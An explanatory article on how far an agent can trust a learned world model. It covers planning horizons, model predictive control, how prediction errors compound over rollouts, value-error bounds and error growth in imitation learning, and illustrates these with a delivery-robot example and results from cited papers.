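# How far ahead an agent should trust its own learned world model

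## World models, rollouts and the several meanings of horizon

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned predictor that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and estimates the next state and often the reward that follows. An agent can use it to compare courses of action before taking one. In 1943, before machines could use such models, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry small working models of the world and use them to predict events. Today world models are used mainly in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and builds a model of its surroundings along the way. A model run several steps ahead takes its own earlier predictions as input, and those may be wrong. How far ahead the agent should look therefore depends on how accurate the model is, and also on what consequences lie further ahead.

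Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, found that computer-vision researchers often mean a video generator, reinforcement-learning researchers mean learned transitions that an agent can plan with, and language-agent developers may mean a text simulation of a website or a social setting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) proposes a definition based on compressing the physical world's state transitions within a finite computing budget. For planning, a narrower sense is more useful. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that separate a world model from an ordinary forecaster: its predictions depend on the agent's actions, it can run repeatedly on its own outputs, and somebody uses the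 result to make decisions.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels along the corridors of a large building. Its state is its position, speed and battery charge, and every half second it picks an action such as "drive forward" or "turn left". It learned its world model from logs of earlier trips. When the robot is 10.00 metres along a corridor, the model predicts that driving forward will bring it to 10.50, but it actually arrives at 10.48. This two-centimetre gap is the one-step error, which is the model's error in predicting the next state from a true state.

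To look further ahead, the robot feeds 10.50 back into the model, gets 11.00, feeds that back in, and so on. This sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. Every prediction after the first starts from a predicted position rather than a measured one, and the gap between predicted and actual positions may stay small or widen, depending on the system.

The robot also needs some way to tell good futures from bad ones. A reward is a number attached to each step, say +1 for a delivered parcel and −10 for a collision. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. A crude example is "stop if anything is closer than a metre". A value function estimates the total future reward from a given state, so it should be high for a charged robot near the right door and low for one with a flat battery on the wrong floor. Conventions differ on what counts as part of the world model.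 Zidan and colleagues include a reward predictor, while Chu and colleagues treat reward, policy and discount as separate from the model but using its predictions.

The discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or 50 seconds for the robot; with γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, or five seconds. The weights shrink gradually, so the effective horizon is a typical length rather than a cutoff. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its full value. *POMRL* (2022), a theoretical work on learning to plan, uses the same formula and separates the discount factor used for planning from the one used to judge the result. For example, an agent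 can plan with 0.9 even though its owner cares about performance at 0.99.

### Four quantities under one name

Papers use the word "horizon" for at least four things. The evaluation horizon is the period over which the agent's performance is judged, perhaps an eight-hour shift for the robot. The planning horizon is the number of future steps the agent considers when it chooses an action, or the equivalent discount factor. The rollout length is the number of consecutive steps the model predicts before it restarts from a real state. The fourth is the number of actions the agent carries out before it takes a new observation.

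Three systems show how much these meanings of horizon can differ. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns directly from video frames and plans towards an image of the goal. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a model for simulated control tasks, with a structure borrowed from mechanics. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, an older general-purpose agent that learns its behaviour from predicted experience.

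| System | Evaluation horizon | Planning horizon | Rollout length | Actions before looking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, from Maes and colleagues | 50 steps | 25 steps | 5 predictions, each covering 5 steps | 25 |
| *HaM-World* | 200 or 500 steps on the core tasks | about 100 steps, through a discount of 0.99 | 6 predictions in the planner | 1 |
| DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* | depends on the benchmark | 333 steps, through the discount | 15 predictions, in training only | 1 |

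Planning horizons and training rollout lengths are easy to confuse. *HaM-World* compares methods in a single "planning horizon" row with the entries 6, 5 and 8. The first two are the lengths of plans that an agent makes while acting. The 8 is the length of the rollouts used to train a reimplementation of DreamerV3, which does not use them when acting.

The evaluation horizon can change a result more than the model does. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested the released LeWorldModel weights on TwoRoom, a simple task in which a dot has to pass through a door. With the same weights, the agent succeeded in 84% of episodes when the goal was 25 frames away and the budget was 50 steps, but in 14% when the goal was 100 frames away and the budget was 150 steps. The test covered one task and a small number of episodes, but the difference is far too large to be noise.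 A success rate reported without its goal distance and step budget is therefore nearly uninterpretable.

### The control loop

The most common way to plan with a world model is model predictive control (MPC), which engineers also call receding-horizon control. For the robot, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The robot reads its sensors and estimates its current state.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences, each H steps long.
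3. The world model produces a rollout for each candidate.
4. The planner scores each rollout by adding up the discounted predicted rewards. It usually adds a terminal value, the value function's estimate for the last predicted state, which stands for everything after the plan ends.
5. The planner keeps the best candidates, draws a new batch close to them, and repeats steps 3 and 4 a few times. This search procedure is the cross-entropy method.
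6. The robot carries out the first action of the winning plan and discards the rest.
7. It returns to step 1 with a fresh observation.

The score of a plan is r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H), where every reward r and the final state s_H are predictions and V is the value function. The planner in *HaM-World* uses H = 6, draws 128 candidates per round, keeps the best 16 and runs six rounds, or at least 4,600 predicted steps for every action taken. Other planners replace the search but still replan after acting. The controller in *LePlanner* (2026), for instance, improves an initial plan through a fixed number of learned refinements, carries out the first block of actions, observes the result and plans again.

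Step 7 makes this closed-loop control, in which the agent responds to new observations. In open-loop control, the agent executes a whole plan without new observations. Many real systems fall between the two. LeWorldModel replans, but only after executing all 25 steps of its plan, so half of its 50-step budget passes between observations.

Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction, because each new rollout starts from a real state, but it does not make the agent look further ahead. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured both effects on simulated robot-arm tasks with distant goals. Planning without feedback succeeded in 23% of episodes, and replanning with MPC succeeded in 30%. Predicting all the way to the goal raised success to 47%, and giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert demonstration raised it to 76%.

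An agent can also keep its plan short and use a terminal value to estimate the return beyond the plan's end. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this to keep a safety-minded planner from being myopic. In its test on a simulated vehicle, five-step plans clearly beat one-step plans, but nine-step plans did no better than five-step ones. The estimate does not always make up for a short horizon so well. For simulated air hockey, *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared DreamerV3 agents trained on rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps. All of them had a value function, yet the 50-step agent beat the others by roughly two goals to one. A value function is also learned, so relying on it replaces errors from the world model with errors in the value estimate.

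### Planning at decision time and training on predicted data

With MPC, the agent plans with the model every time it acts, which is called decision-time planning. An agent can instead use the model during training. The model generates rollouts, a learning algorithm uses them to improve a policy, and the trained policy then acts without the model. DreamerV3 works this way. Textbooks call this background planning, and many papers call it training "in imagination". Both approaches differ from model-free learning, which improves a policy or value function using only real experience and so isn't exposed to errors in predicted trajectories.

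Model errors affect decision-time planning while the agent is acting, and background planning during training. A decision-time planner is exposed to the model's errors at every step, but it also gets a fresh observation at every step. It can take on a new goal at once, although the robot has to wait while it computes. In background planning, the computation happens during training, and so does the damage. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can take a corner at full speed, training can teach the policy to do that, and the policy will keep doing it later without using the model again. More frequent observations will not remove the habit, but further training on real experience might. Some systems combine the two methods, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from 2020, which uses a learned policy to propose moves and a search inside its learned model to refine them.

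For an agent that plans at decision time, the question of how far ahead to trust its model is about how long its plans should be, while for an agent that trains on predicted data, it is about how long the training rollouts should be. A good answer to one question may not be a good answer to the other.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent could adjust its reliance on the model if it could tell where the model is weak. Distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty helps with this. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world. On a wet floor the wheels sometimes slip and sometimes grip, and no amount of data will let the robot predict which comes next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If the robot has never entered the new wing of the building, its predictions there are guesses, and a few trips would improve them.

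The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is thin, so a wide spread in their predictions signals that they may be unreliable. Chua, Calandra and colleagues set the pattern for later work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). They trained five neural networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data, to output a probability distribution over next states. The width of each distribution captures aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks captures epistemic uncertainty. To carry both through a rollout, they simulated many copies of the current state and scored each plan by its average reward over all copies. In one variant, each copy stayed with a single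 network throughout the rollout. *Particle MPC for Uncertain and Learning-Based Control* (2021) describes a simpler method, which trains every network on the same data but from different random initial weights.

Disagreement between the networks is only an estimate of the model's error, because five networks with the same design and nearly the same data can all make the same mistake. A planner compares thousands of action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, so it favours errors that make a plan look better than it is. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a glass door, and the route behind the door is shorter, the search will tend to find that route. Choosing plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them is called model exploitation. A common defence is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score wherever the networks' predictions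 differ. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* observes that the size of this penalty reflects how much the agent trusts its model.

### What a longer horizon buys and costs

The central question is which planning horizon H gives the best performance in the real environment when the learned model and the evaluation horizon are fixed. Performance suffers when H is small because the agent ignores consequences that arrive later. It also suffers when H is large, because the agent chooses between plans using predictions built on other predictions, and the search has more opportunity to exploit errors in those predictions. Maes and colleagues describe this trade-off for their own planner and add that longer rollouts take more computation. There is no reason to expect the best H to be the same for every model or task.

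Short rollouts can limit a planner even when its model has no error. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced their learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and kept the rollouts at five steps. The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model achieved 40% at the longer distance, so model error explained almost none of the failures there. Their planner scored rollouts by how close they came to the target and had no terminal value, so the result may overstate the problem for planners that have one. It still shows that frequent replanning doesn't always make up for short rollouts, even with an accurate model.

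One-step accuracy also does not determine how far ahead a model is useful. Singh compared three LeWorldModel checkpoints and found that those with lower one-step error succeeded more often on nearby goals. On distant goals this ordering did not hold, and the two most accurate checkpoints finished further from the goal than random actions did.

A planning horizon that gives good average performance can still be too short for safety. Suppose the robot rolls down a ramp at two metres per second with a heavy load and needs eight metres to stop. With a planning horizon of five half-second steps, its rollouts cover only five metres. A closed door at the bottom first appears in a rollout when it is five metres away, too late for the robot to avoid a collision. Every earlier plan was free of collisions, and every prediction in it may have been correct. A terminal value helps only if it has already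 been trained to reflect the danger of speed on a ramp. In robust control theory, each plan must instead end in a state from which a known backup controller can keep the system safe for ever. Here that means planning to a standstill, which takes eight seconds of steady braking, or sixteen chained predictions about the wheels, the load and the slope.

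## How one-step prediction errors grow over a rollout

The robot chains sixteen predictions on the ramp. Whether the last one is useful depends on how large the one-step errors are and on how much the system grows or shrinks them in later steps. A short inequality relates these two factors.

### The basic bound

Let e be the largest one-step error, and let L be the most by which the model stretches a difference between two states in one step. If two starting positions are 1 cm apart, the model's predictions for the same action are at most L cm apart. Mathematicians call L the Lipschitz constant of the model. Let d_k be the gap between the predicted and the true state after k steps. The rollout starts from a real state, so d₀ = 0. After that, two things contribute to the gap at each step:

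- The model starts from a state that is already off by d_k, and stretches this to at most L × d_k.
- The model would be wrong even from the true state, by at most e.

Together these give d_(k+1) ≤ L × d_k + e. Starting from zero, the limit on the gap is e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps it is

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eH when L = 1. Solving for H gives a trusted horizon, the number of steps for which the error is sure to stay within a tolerance τ:

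H = ln(1 + τ(L − 1)/e) / ln L.

The table works this out for a tolerance of 0.2.

| Stretch per step (L) | Largest error after 50 steps, e = 0.01 | Trusted horizon, e = 0.01 | Trusted horizon, e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 steps | 200 steps |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | about 11 steps | about 32 steps |

Suppose each prediction adds an error of e = 0.01 and each step multiplies the existing error by L. With L = 0.9, the total error levels off at e/(1 − L) = 0.1, so it never exceeds a tolerance of 0.2, though it would exceed a tolerance of 0.05 after six steps. With L = 1, errors add up, and a model that is ten times more accurate stays within tolerance for ten times as many steps. With L = 1.1, the same improvement extends the horizon from about 11 steps to about 32, and each further tenfold improvement adds only about 24 steps. The benefit of better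 data and longer training therefore depends heavily on L, a property of the system that the engineer often can't change.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the bound for worlds with randomness. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one has to move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. Its L is the smaller of the model's constant and the real world's, which tightens the bound when a network has learned a function that is less smooth than the real dynamics. Deriving the bound with the model's constant requires e to hold only at true states, while using the world's constant requires it to hold at predicted states too. The theorem covers both cases by requiring accuracy e at every state, which no test on recorded data can establish.

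Asadi and colleagues also showed that the bound is exact when the dynamics are linear and the model has a constant bias, so that every error points the same way. Errors with random signs partly cancel. With L = 1, fifty independent errors of typical size 0.01 add up to about 0.07, rather than 0.5. In experiments on balancing a pole and swinging a pendulum, Asadi and colleagues capped the size of the network's weights to keep L down, and an intermediate cap gave the best policies. A very tight cap presumably stops the network from representing the real motion, so e rises as L falls.

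A single value of L can hide how errors in one part of the state affect another. Suppose the robot's model gets the change in speed on the ramp wrong by 2 cm per second at every half-second step, always in the same direction. Speed errors neither grow nor shrink on their own, so after sixteen steps they add up to 32 cm per second. But each speed error also feeds into position, and by then the predicted position is off by 1.2 metres. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the general case for linear dynamics. It replaces L^i with the most that i steps together can stretch an error, and shows that coupling between parts of the state can make errors grow faster than the horizon for a while, even where single-step growth rates look harmless.

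Different parts of a state can have different trusted horizons. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) gives each direction in state space its own growth rate λ, so that L = e^λ in that direction, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Strictly, the theorem is about how much a model's error changes when a symmetry, such as a rotation, is applied to a situation, but the sum has the same form and the same three outcomes: a floor, linear growth or exponential growth. These different growth rates are why astronomers can predict eclipses millennia ahead while weather forecasts fail after about two weeks.

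Since λ is a property of the dynamics, an agent can estimate it from the learned model and compute the horizon from that, but a horizon that comes from the model alone is only as good as the model's growth rates. Wang tried this on a 40-variable toy model of the atmosphere. A network with the system's symmetry built in recovered the growth rates almost exactly, while an ordinary network with the same data overestimated the fastest one more than threefold. Wang then used these rates to decide when to take a fixed number of new observations. Forecast errors exceeded the tolerance 10% of the time with the accurate rates and 63% with the inflated ones, because the inflated rates used up the observations too early.

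### Unfamiliar inputs

A model can be wrong because it cannot represent the world, or because its input is unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can easily miss the second problem because they usually measure the one-step error e on recorded states, and a rollout soon reaches states unlike those.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) uses a small video game to show that two models with the same one-step error can produce very different rollouts. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts every pixel from the current image alone. A single image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model has to guess its next position, but it can predict everything else exactly. In a rollout from the model with the lowest possible one-step error, a misplaced bullseye produced an image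 that never occurs in the real game. The next prediction was then wrong in more places, and within a few steps the targets themselves had dissolved. Another model of the same type made identical errors on real images but sensible predictions from the unrealistic ones, so its targets stayed intact and, unlike the first model, it was useful for planning.

One remedy is to train the model on its own outputs, with the true next state as the target, so that it learns to correct its errors. Talvitie proved that if the world is deterministic and the rollout's actions do not depend on the state, the error on self-generated inputs gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted return than one-step error does. In a random world, however, this training can penalise a perfect model. Suppose a fair coin is flipped once and then stays as it fell. The real coin and the model's simulated coin will land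 differently half the time. If the real coin shows heads and the simulated coin shows tails, a perfect model will predict that the simulated coin stays tails, but the training target is heads, so the prediction counts as an error.

Another remedy is to predict the distant state directly. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a false fact in a text-based world model. The fact persisted in rollouts where the model's predicted states were fed back in as input, but faded when the model reasoned its way to the final state without that feedback.

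*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the error growth inside the model, described above, from the amplification that begins when an agent acts on a prediction. The action changes the real state and therefore the next observation. This feedback can make errors worse, but a controller that responds to its observations can also use it to reduce them.

### From wrong states to wrong returns

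An agent cares about predicted states mostly because they determine predicted reward. The classic result here is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares the value of one fixed policy in the real world and in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

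V is the true value, V̂ is the value according to the model, and ε_R is the largest error in predicted reward. ε_T is the largest total difference between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, so the model misplaces at most ε_T/2 of the probability. Reward errors contribute to the value error in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Transition errors contribute in proportion to its square, because each one can make the predicted reward wrong at every later step.

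The square makes the bound useless surprisingly fast. Take γ = 0.99, for which the largest possible value is 100, and a model with perfect rewards that misplaces 5% of the probability at each step. The lemma limits the error to 495, about five times more than any error could be. Lobel and Parr traced this to double counting. The usual proof charges for another 5% at every step for ever, and so after twenty steps it has misplaced more probability than exists. They instead tracked the share that is still in the right place, which is at least 0.95^t after t steps, and obtained

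|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same model this gives 83. With 1% misplaced per step, the old bound gives 99 and the new one about 50.

Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this bound, so no tighter bound is possible from these quantities alone. In their example, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and another gives no reward. At each step, the model wrongly moves a little probability from the first state to the second, and none of it returns. This has the same effect as extra discounting. If the model moves 1% per step, an effective horizon of 100 steps shrinks to about 50.

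So even the tight bound is for a worst case, in which every error is permanent and takes the agent from the best state to the worst. Most errors are milder. The lemma's error measure also doesn't depend on how far apart two states are. If the robot's model predicts 10.50 metres with certainty and the robot arrives at 10.48, the error counts as much as if the model had put the robot in another building. Asadi and colleagues avoid this by measuring error with the Wasserstein distance. If reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance, their bound on the value error is γK_R e/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)). This bound is finite only while γL is below 1, so a system with L = 1.1 needs an effective horizon of less than 11 steps.

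*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that sharper analysis cannot remove the dependence on the horizon, so further progress has to come from how people train models. That seems right for guarantees that must hold in every possible world, but it leaves open how errors grow in the systems people actually model.

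### Measured growth

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) made the most systematic early measurements in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. They trained neural networks on a simple linear system whose growth rate they could set, then on simulated robots and on data from a real quadcopter and a walking robot. The system's own dynamics mattered most. In stable versions of the linear system, the error soon reached a steady level instead of multiplying. In unstable versions, it diverged so fast that they could not plot it. More noise lowered the best achievable accuracy but did not make the error grow faster. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 did not make it grow faster either, as long as they held the overall strength of the dynamics fixed. Changes to the network's size and training had little effect on the linear system. These results agree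 well with the inequality, in which L sets the shape of the error curve and e sets its scale.

A flat error curve doesn't mean that a model's predictions are useful. Lambert and colleagues found that errors usually levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the linear system, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks. A stable system stays near its resting point, so any constant prediction has a bounded error, even though it contains no information about which action is better.

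*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) measured how prediction error grows in simulated driving by replaying the real action sequence inside the model, so that any gap came from the model and not from different choices by the policy. The average error in predicted reward rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth, a factor of 4.3. If every step added the same error, the factor would be 5, so there is no sign of exponential growth, though five steps are too few to rule it out. The model also predicted too many collisions and departures from the road, which makes longer rollouts look worse than they should.

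Worst-case bounds and measurements differ most clearly in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026). Graph world models represent the world as a network of linked items, such as the tools and subtasks of a software agent, and pass information along the links at each step. Song and Cai derived the same bound as above, but split L into two factors, one for how densely connected the graph is and one for the size of the model's weights. When the model also predicts the links, errors in the items and errors in the links each increase the other. L then becomes a two-by-two table of stretch factors, and the combined growth rate is higher than either rate alone.

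Estimates of L, the upper bound on how much one step can multiply an error, ran from 8.7 for a simple chain of 50 items to 225 for a graph in which all 50 were connected to each other. Even 8.7 would allow errors to grow by a factor of about 10^29 over 32 steps. But the median squared error at 32 steps was only 0.0005 for the chain and 0.00017 for the fully connected graph, which had the smallest error despite having by far the largest L. Five of the six model types were more accurate at 8 steps than at 1, and their errors grew only slightly after that. The simulated system with fixed links damps disturbances strongly, and L doesn't reflect this because it is calculated by multiplying worst cases. Some runs did diverge, including all three on graphs with a few heavily connected hubs, where L was only 24.

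Song and Cai report that error grew faster when estimates of L were higher, but the differences in growth between graph types were tiny. What a model had seen in training mattered more here than the formula for L. When the links changed over time, models trained on changing links had about one-eleventh the error at 32 steps of models trained on fixed links, and they did better in all 36 comparisons.

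### Where the standard account fails

How one-step prediction errors affect a rollout depends on the kind of error as well as its size. The usual explanation, that small errors compound until a long rollout is worthless, leaves this out because it treats error as a single quantity that starts small and grows. This omission is a deeper problem than the explanation's exceptions, such as stable systems.

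Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that world models tend to continue a motion without accounting for the forces behind it. They tested DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker. They extrapolated each state in a rollout at constant velocity and measured the squared gap between the result and the next state. Real walking produces gaps whenever a foot hits the ground. They then varied the floor's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. With little friction the walker slipped, and its average reward fell from about 650 to about 200.

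Once rollouts were 64 steps (1.6 seconds) long, the measure rose as friction fell in the physics simulator but stayed flat in the model's rollouts. The fitted slope was −0.22 for the simulator and −0.01 for the model, with an uncertainty range for the model that included zero. Two more training runs gave the same result. The model did respond when the researchers added noise to the walker's joint positions, so it was not insensitive to everything. The measure was just as flat for a model trained across the whole range of friction, which rules out a lack of slippery floors in training as the cause.

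The title claims somewhat more than the evidence shows, which is only that DreamerV3's rollouts fail to respond to friction. The rollouts are not smooth extrapolations, because a purely kinematic model would have a gap of zero, whereas DreamerV3's was about 180 times larger than that of the real physics over 16 steps and about 30 times larger over 64. The model also saw just five observations before each rollout, covering an eighth of a second and less than one stride, which may be too little for any model to tell that a floor is slippery. When both the policy and the model had trained on all levels of friction, the difference between the two slopes was too uncertain to establish. The results come from only one walker and one family of models.

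Even with those limits, the result describes a failure that can't be detected from the inequality. If the delivery robot's model does not represent grip, it will predict the same stopping distance on a wet ramp as on a dry one. Its one-step error on dry floors may be tiny, and more training there may reduce it further. The inequality still holds on the wet ramp, but with a different e that nobody has measured. In Schäfer and colleagues' data, even the real physics showed no effect of friction over 16 steps, so a check on rollouts that short would have found nothing wrong.

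Planning makes this worse because the planner chooses which states to query the model on. You and colleagues proved that if the predicted cost of every candidate plan is within g of its true cost, the chosen plan costs at most 2g more than the best one, because the model may overestimate the best plan's cost by g and underestimate the chosen plan's by g. The bound therefore depends on the largest error over all the candidates, including those that lead far outside the training data. Average error on recorded data does not limit g, which can be arbitrarily large even when that average is zero. Overestimating a plan's cost does harm only if that plan is the best one, but underestimating any plan's cost can lead to model exploitation.

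In their experiments, success rates differed by 14 percentage points between training runs that differed only in the random seed. One-step validation error was essentially uncorrelated with success, but a score computed on the states that the planner's own candidate plans reached was correlated with it. These results fit Singh's finding that the most accurate LeWorldModel checkpoints were no better at reaching distant goals. Anyone calculating a trusted horizon should therefore measure e on the plans the planner considers, by carrying out a sample of them and comparing the results with the rollouts.

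## How small mistakes compound when a policy copies an expert

Errors can compound even without a world model, because an agent's actions determine which states it reaches. The clearest case is imitation learning, in which an agent learns a policy from an expert's demonstrations. Any growth in error then comes from the feedback loop between the policy's actions and the states they lead to, and an agent that plans with a model acts in the same loop.

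### Behaviour cloning and drift

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. An engineer records the states an expert visits and the action the expert takes in each, then trains a policy to predict the action from the state. For the delivery robot, the expert could be a person steering it by joystick for a few days. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the method to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work, in which a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

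Bagnell illustrates the problem with a driving game. A human drives laps down the middle of the track, and a policy learns to steer from the screen image. Sooner or later the policy steers a little differently from the human, and the kart leaves the centre. The screen now looks unlike most of the training images, so another error becomes more likely, and the kart drifts to the edge and falls off. Neither underfitting nor overfitting explains this, since a simple linear policy could predict the human's steering well, and its error on held-out data was close to its training error. It still failed three or four times per lap. More demonstrations did not help, because a driver who never drifts provides no examples of recovery.

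Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw the same thing in Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of being pressed against one. The cloned policy often ended up in that position and stayed there. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an example from self-driving. In the recordings, a car that is braking nearly always brakes at the next step too, so a policy that takes its own previous action as input learns to repeat it, and keeps braking after one mistaken touch of the brake.

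### From T² to T

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states on the expert's own trajectories. The argument has two parts:

- Until the first disagreement, learner and expert are on the same trajectory, so the learner's error rate is the one measured in training. Over T steps, the chance of any disagreement is at most Tε.
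- After the first disagreement the learner may be in unfamiliar states, and the training error no longer limits anything. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert, which adds at most T.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner has at most a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path, and leaving it adds at most 100 to the cost, so the bound is 10.

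This estimate can be reached exactly. If the error rate is 0.001 at every step and the first mistake is fatal, the expected extra cost is about 4.9. If the same total error falls entirely on the first step, the policy fails there with probability 0.1 and incurs the cost of all 100 steps, so the expected extra cost is exactly 10. Bagnell adds that T should stand for how long a mistake can keep causing harm, which may be much shorter than the episode.

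The extra cost is much lower if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues start from a trajectory on which the learner chooses every action. They hand the last action to the expert, then the last two, and so on until the expert chooses every action. Each handover changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the learner and expert disagree at that step. Adding up the T handovers gives an extra cost of at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the learner reaches.

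For u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1, a hundred times smaller than before. If the robot drifts 10 centimetres off the centre line, a competent driver can bring it back in a few steps, so u is small. If it drives down a staircase, nobody can undo the damage, so u is close to T and the bound is again close to T²ε.

To get a low error rate on the learner's own states, the learner needs training data from those states. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects it as follows:

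1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run this policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε, plus a term that shrinks as the rounds continue. ε is the error of the best available policy on all the states visited during training. Those states are more varied than the expert's, so a policy of limited capacity may well have a higher error on them. The comparison of 10 with 0.1 assumes that the error is no higher.

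In the kart game, DAgger collected one lap of data per round. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,200 units long, the best version travelled 3,030 on average. During part of that version's training, the expert took some of the actions, which freed Mario when he was stuck and made the data more varied.

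Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses each predicted letter as an input for the next, as in a rollout. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Data as Demonstrator, which extends DAgger to general multi-step prediction and is closely related to Talvitie's remedy of training a world model on its own outputs.

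### When the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap between cloning from recorded data and learning with an expert on call came from how earlier work measured error. Their analysis uses the share of whole trajectories that contain at least one mistake, instead of the average error per step. For over a decade before that, researchers took the T² bound to mean that cloning was fundamentally worse.

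The same ε can correspond to very different shares of trajectories with mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, up to 10% of trajectories contain a mistake, and the extra cost can reach 10 if every mistake falls in a different trajectory. If the policy is instead wrong at every step of one trajectory in a thousand and right everywhere else, ε is still 0.001, but the extra cost is at most 0.1.

Log-loss, the standard loss for training language models, controls the share of trajectories in which the policy ever disagrees with the expert. The penalty for each expert action is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave that action. Over an episode, the penalties add up to log(1/P), where P is the probability the policy gave the expert's entire action sequence, so minimising the sum fits the policy to whole trajectories. Foster and colleagues then note that learner and expert share a trajectory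 until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, which lets the proof move from the expert's states to the learner's without weakening the bound.

For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that with probability 1 − δ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R ln(2N/δ)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, N the number of candidate policies and R the largest possible total reward. T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and R = 100, the shortfall is at most 1.4 with 95% confidence, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

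R and N can still depend on the horizon T. R grows with T if the agent can earn a reward at every step, and ln N grows with T if the learner trains a separate policy for each step instead of one network for all of them.

| Shortfall for a fixed number of demonstrations | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward capped, such as one reward per delivery | does not depend on T | grows as T |
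| Reward of up to 1 at every step | grows as T | grows as T² |

Nearly all practical systems use one network for all steps. Foster and colleagues also proved that, in this case, no algorithm can in general do better than order T/n when rewards arrive at every step, even if it can query the expert and every mistake is recoverable. DAgger therefore has no general advantage over cloning with log-loss in this setting. Imitation is harder when the expert's actions are partly random. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow as T², so an episode ten times as long may need a hundred times as many.

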